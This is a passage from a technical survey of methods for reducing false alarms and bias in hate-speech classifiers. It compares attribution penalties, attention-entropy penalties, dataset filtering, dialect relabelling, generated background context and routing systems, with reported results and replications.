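| Model relies mainly on | Classification loss | φ([group]) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| [group] | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.10 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.50 |
| "parasites" | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.175 |

Without the penalty, training would favour the first solution because its classification loss is lower. With the penalty, it favours the second.

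Here φ is the average effect of hiding the group name across many contexts, so it mostly measures the effect of the name by itself. The model can still treat "[group]" and "parasites" together as worse than either word alone, which it could not do if the developers deleted all group names.

The next table shows results for BERT trained on Gab posts, with false alarms measured on New York Times articles. The last two columns come from a replication by Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*.

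| Method | F1 on Gab | Recall on Gab | News articles wrongly flagged | F1, replication | News articles wrongly flagged, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 66.8 | 22.2% | 60.1 | 29.5% |
| Group names deleted | 63.4 | 60.1 | 10.2% | 57.8 | 15.7% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 16.8% | 64.2 | 25.4% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 9.9% | – | – |

In the original study, the strong penalty cut false alarms as much as deleting the names did, but without the loss of recall. But precision on Gab posts fell from 70% to 64%, so the model raised more false alarms there. After training with the penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of influential words, while words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" rose by several hundred.

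The replication gives weaker support. False alarms on news articles fell by only 4 percentage points, less than the usual variation between training runs. For BERT trained on Stormfront, the strong penalty reduced false alarms from 7.7% to 4.6% in the original study, but in the replication they rose slightly, from 8.1% to 9.1%.

A simpler version, which hides the name without varying the words around it, reduced false alarms on news articles to about 10% in both studies. But it also lowered precision on posts from the social network Gab, from 65% to 50% in the replication, so a larger share of the posts it flagged were false alarms.

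Purohit and colleagues also tried the penalty on another set of tweets. Precision rose from 49% to 81% and recall from 53% to 56%. This is a surprisingly large gain from penalising a few names, and it is not strong evidence that the method works on new data, because the test tweets came from the same collection as the training tweets.

The method's results depend heavily on which words are on the list. Attanasio and colleagues applied it to misogyny detection with a list of 24 names, then removed "woman" and "women" from the list. AUC on template sentences about women fell from 0.78 to 0.69, slightly below the 0.71 of BERT with no penalty. Even with the full list, F1 on test tweets was 60, compared with 70 for BERT with no penalty.

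### Penalising narrow attention

Attanasio and colleagues wanted a method that needs no list. Their penalty applies to any word whose new vector, in a layer of the transformer, draws on only a few words in the sentence. They measure this with entropy:

Hᵢ = −Σ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the share of word i's attention that goes to word j. Entropy is highest when a word's attention is spread evenly. The total loss is the classification loss minus α times the sum of each layer's average entropy, so spreading attention lowers the loss.

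In the sentence "Girl, I adore you", if "Girl" gives 85% of its attention to itself and 5% to each of the other three words, its entropy is about 0.59. If it gives 25% to each word, its entropy is 1.39. (The method's rescaling step makes such differences smaller.) In the researchers' illustration, BERT flags a friendly sentence because of "Girl" when it should rely on "adore" and "you". The penalty encourages the model to mix information from those words into the vector for "Girl".

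This may not be enough to stop the false alarm, because the final step can still give a lot of weight to whatever remains of "Girl".

The researchers tested the method on three datasets. F1 is for hateful test tweets from the same dataset, and AUC is for template sentences.

| Dataset | AUC, ordinary BERT | AUC, with penalty | F1, ordinary BERT | F1, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | 0.71 | 0.80 | 70 | 71 |
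| Misogyny, Italian | 0.47 | 0.49 | 84 | 85 |
| Several kinds of hate, English | 0.69 | 0.74 | 70 | 92 |

The first row is encouraging. In the second, both models are at chance on the template sentences, so the penalty did not fix the problem in Italian. The large rise in F1 in the third row is misleading, because 88% of the test tweets are hateful and a program that flagged every tweet would score 94. The model with the penalty ranked the template sentences better than ordinary BERT did, but the published F1 scores for those sentences imply that, at the threshold used, it flagged roughly nine in ten of the harmless ones, compared with about a quarter for ordinary BERT.

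Attanasio and colleagues report that false negatives fell by 15% on average, but it is unclear whether they mean missed hate or false alarms. They describe false positives as hateful texts labelled harmless, which reverses the usual meaning, and their examples are harmless tweets that the new model stopped flagging. On the English misogyny tweets, the published scores imply about 3 percentage points fewer false alarms and almost no change in missed hate.

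The entropy values can also help developers find gaps in their lists of group names, because words with unusually low entropy in an ordinary model tend to be ones it relies on too much. For the Italian misogyny dataset, these included the words for "beautiful" and "shut up", and for the third dataset, "okay". Few people would put these words on a list of group names.

### Why automated debiasing often fell short

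Zhou and colleagues used Founta's tweets to test two methods that had worked on other language tasks. The first method trains two models together. One receives only the number of trigger words in a tweet, and the other receives the whole tweet. If a tweet labeled toxic contains a swear word and the first model gives it a 95% chance of being toxic, the combined prediction is nearly right, so the second model learns little from that tweet. It learns mainly from tweets whose labels can't be predicted from trigger words. After training, developers discard the first model.

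The method requires trigger words that predict the label reasonably well. Group names and slurs each appeared in less than 5% of the training tweets, so models that counted only those words were too inaccurate to use. The researchers could apply it only to swear words and to the full list of triggers.

The study reports that both versions greatly reduced false alarms on swear words but did worse on the ordinary test set. With the swear-word version, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, and false alarms on tweets with group names rose from 10% to 14%. The study also describes large reductions for slurs, but its table gives 86% both before and after for the swear-word version. Some of the drop in accuracy may not be real, because many test labels were wrong.

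The second method removes easy training tweets, which a model can often label from single words. The researchers kept a third of the tweets. In the best selections, the correlation between swear words and the toxic label fell from 0.67 to 0.58, which is still strong. Models trained on these tweets kept their accuracy and raised fewer false alarms on group names, but improved little on swear words.

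The effect of such filtering is hard to predict. Training on only the easiest tweets also reduced false alarms on swear words and group names, even though swear words predicted the label better in those tweets than before filtering (a correlation of 0.77). This was not a good solution because F1 fell for tweets with any kind of trigger word, but it shows that a weaker association in the data does not guarantee a less biased model.

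Dialect bias was even harder to reduce. The debiased models still flagged too many tweets in African American English, and weakening the association with dialect did not make them less likely to flag tweets by Black users. A likely reason is that the labels were biased. A method that adjusts how a model learns from those labels still trains it to reproduce them.

Zhou and colleagues changed the training labels. They used GPT-3 to translate tweets from African American English into white-aligned English, and if a classifier judged the translation harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This would work for "I saw his ass yesterday", since Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a low toxicity score. The model trained on the new labels showed less bias by dialect and race than the debiased models. They present the method as a proof of concept. If the translation softens real abuse,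 the method will label that abuse harmless and train the classifier to miss it.

### Supplying background knowledge

None of these methods gives a model knowledge it lacks, but a developer can add information to the input. For an LLM classifier, this can be as simple as writing a better instruction, like the detailed prompt that removed most of GPT-4's false alarms on counter-speech. For implicit hate, the missing information is often about the world. Adding the unstated premise made hostile arguments in SoftHateBench much easier to detect, but the researchers supplied that premise themselves.

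Brook and Markov had Gemini 2.0 Flash write background for each post, covering the people and events the post mentions and any implied meaning. They did not mention hate speech in the prompt, to avoid suggesting an answer. A second model turned the post and the background into separate vectors, and a small classifier took both as input.

Giving the classifier background information, kept separate from the post, raised F1 on Latent Hatred from 72 to 75. Looking up names in Wikipedia instead lowered it to 70, partly because the program often failed to recognise names in informal tweets. Having Gemini rewrite the post to include the background also lowered F1, to 71. Keeping the post separate seems to matter because the background is usually more than four times as long and can obscure it.

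The method worked better on memes from a misogyny dataset, where it raised F1 from 79 to 85. But asking Gemini directly whether a meme was misogynous gave an F1 of 86, so the extra classifier was useful only for the tweets.

The background also caused new errors. Of about 4,300 test tweets, the classifier missed 158 hateful ones that it had caught without the background, and flagged 187 harmless ones that it had passed. One new miss was an open call to kill all Christians, perhaps because the neutral explanation made the whole input look descriptive. One new false alarm was a tweet warning people not to join the Groypers, a white nationalist movement. The classifier seems to have reacted to the background's description of the movement's racist and antisemitic views. Background knowledge can therefore introduce hateful keywords that the post did not contain.

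### Routing posts to different methods

Running a large language model on every post is slow, and many posts do not need it. FAID, the system that Wang and colleagues describe in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, uses a small BERT model to sort posts into three kinds:

- If the intent seems clear from the wording, a small model labels the post directly.
- If the post refers to a particular person, place or event, a large language model explains the reference, and a small model labels the post and explanation together.
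- If the meaning depends on missing context, a large language model infers the context and applies a set of written rules. The system developed these rules by revising them after mistakes on a few labelled examples.

The table compares its accuracy with that of GPT-4 alone and DuPL, a system in which language models argue about possible signs of hate.

| Dataset | GPT-4 | DuPL | FAID |
|---|---|---|---|
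| SBIC (English) | 75% | 80% | 82% |
| Latent Hatred (English) | 64% | 67% | 70% |
| State ToxiCN (Chinese) | 72% | 74% | 75% |
| ProsCons (Chinese) | 83% | 80% | 91% |

FAID was the most accurate on all four datasets, but DuPL had a higher F1 on Latent Hatred and State ToxiCN. FAID was also faster than DuPL, taking 1.8 seconds per post on SBIC compared with 6.4. The small models took less than 0.1 seconds.

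For the second kind of post, FAID has an advantage over GPT-4 alone in this comparison because it can adapt to the test posts. It first predicts their labels, then trains on the predictions that its models share, without using the correct labels. On a new collection, it might do worse unless this training were repeated.

Routing saves time but loses some accuracy. When the researchers used the slow third method on posts with apparently clear intent, accuracy on those posts rose from 82% to 89% on SBIC and from 64% to 71% on Latent Hatred, though it fell on ProsCons. Sorting errors were a smaller problem, since having people assign the categories raised overall accuracy on the two English datasets by less than 1 percentage point.

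One of FAID's remaining false alarms also occurred on the fast route. A Chinese comment used a swear word and called a player a "maniac" to praise his skill. The system sent it to the small model, which flagged it, an error Wang and colleagues attribute to that model's heavy reliance on negative words. Using a large language model did not stop FAID from missing hate either. It missed the remark hinting at why a woman got promoted and the one about enjoying "camp facilities", although it sent both to the more thorough methods. A router can save work on easy posts, but if it judges difficulty from the wording, it will mistake aggressive praise for an easy case.

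### Comparing the effects

The studies use different tests, so the next table compares only the direction of the results.

| Remedy | False alarms | Misses | Evidence from other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless sentences with group names | More even across groups | Slightly more even across groups | A similar method did not help a misogyny classifier |
| Examples that fool the model | Fewer | Fewer | Very few misses on short tweets, but many false alarms |
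| Edited pairs | Usually more | Fewer | Both effects appeared on tweets from other datasets |
| Penalty on listed names | Fewer on news articles | Little change | A replication found a smaller benefit or none |
| Penalty on narrow attention | Mixed | Unclear | Better ranking of English templates, but not Italian ones |
| Relabelling by dialect | Fewer for African American English | Unclear | Tested as a proof of concept |
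| Generated background | Some removed, some added | Some removed, some added | Helped with both tweets and memes |
| Routing | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | Higher accuracy on four datasets, after training on test posts |

Methods that weaken the link between group names and hate mainly reduce false alarms, and adding new hateful examples mainly reduces missed hate. A developer could combine the two, for instance by training on edited pairs with a penalty for relying on group names, but none of these studies tested that combination.

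The choice also depends on what the classifier is for. If moderators check every flag, training on edited pairs may be worthwhile because it helps the classifier find more hate. If the platform removes posts automatically, even the lowest false alarm rate on news articles, 4.6%, would be far too high where hate is as rare as it was on Twitter.
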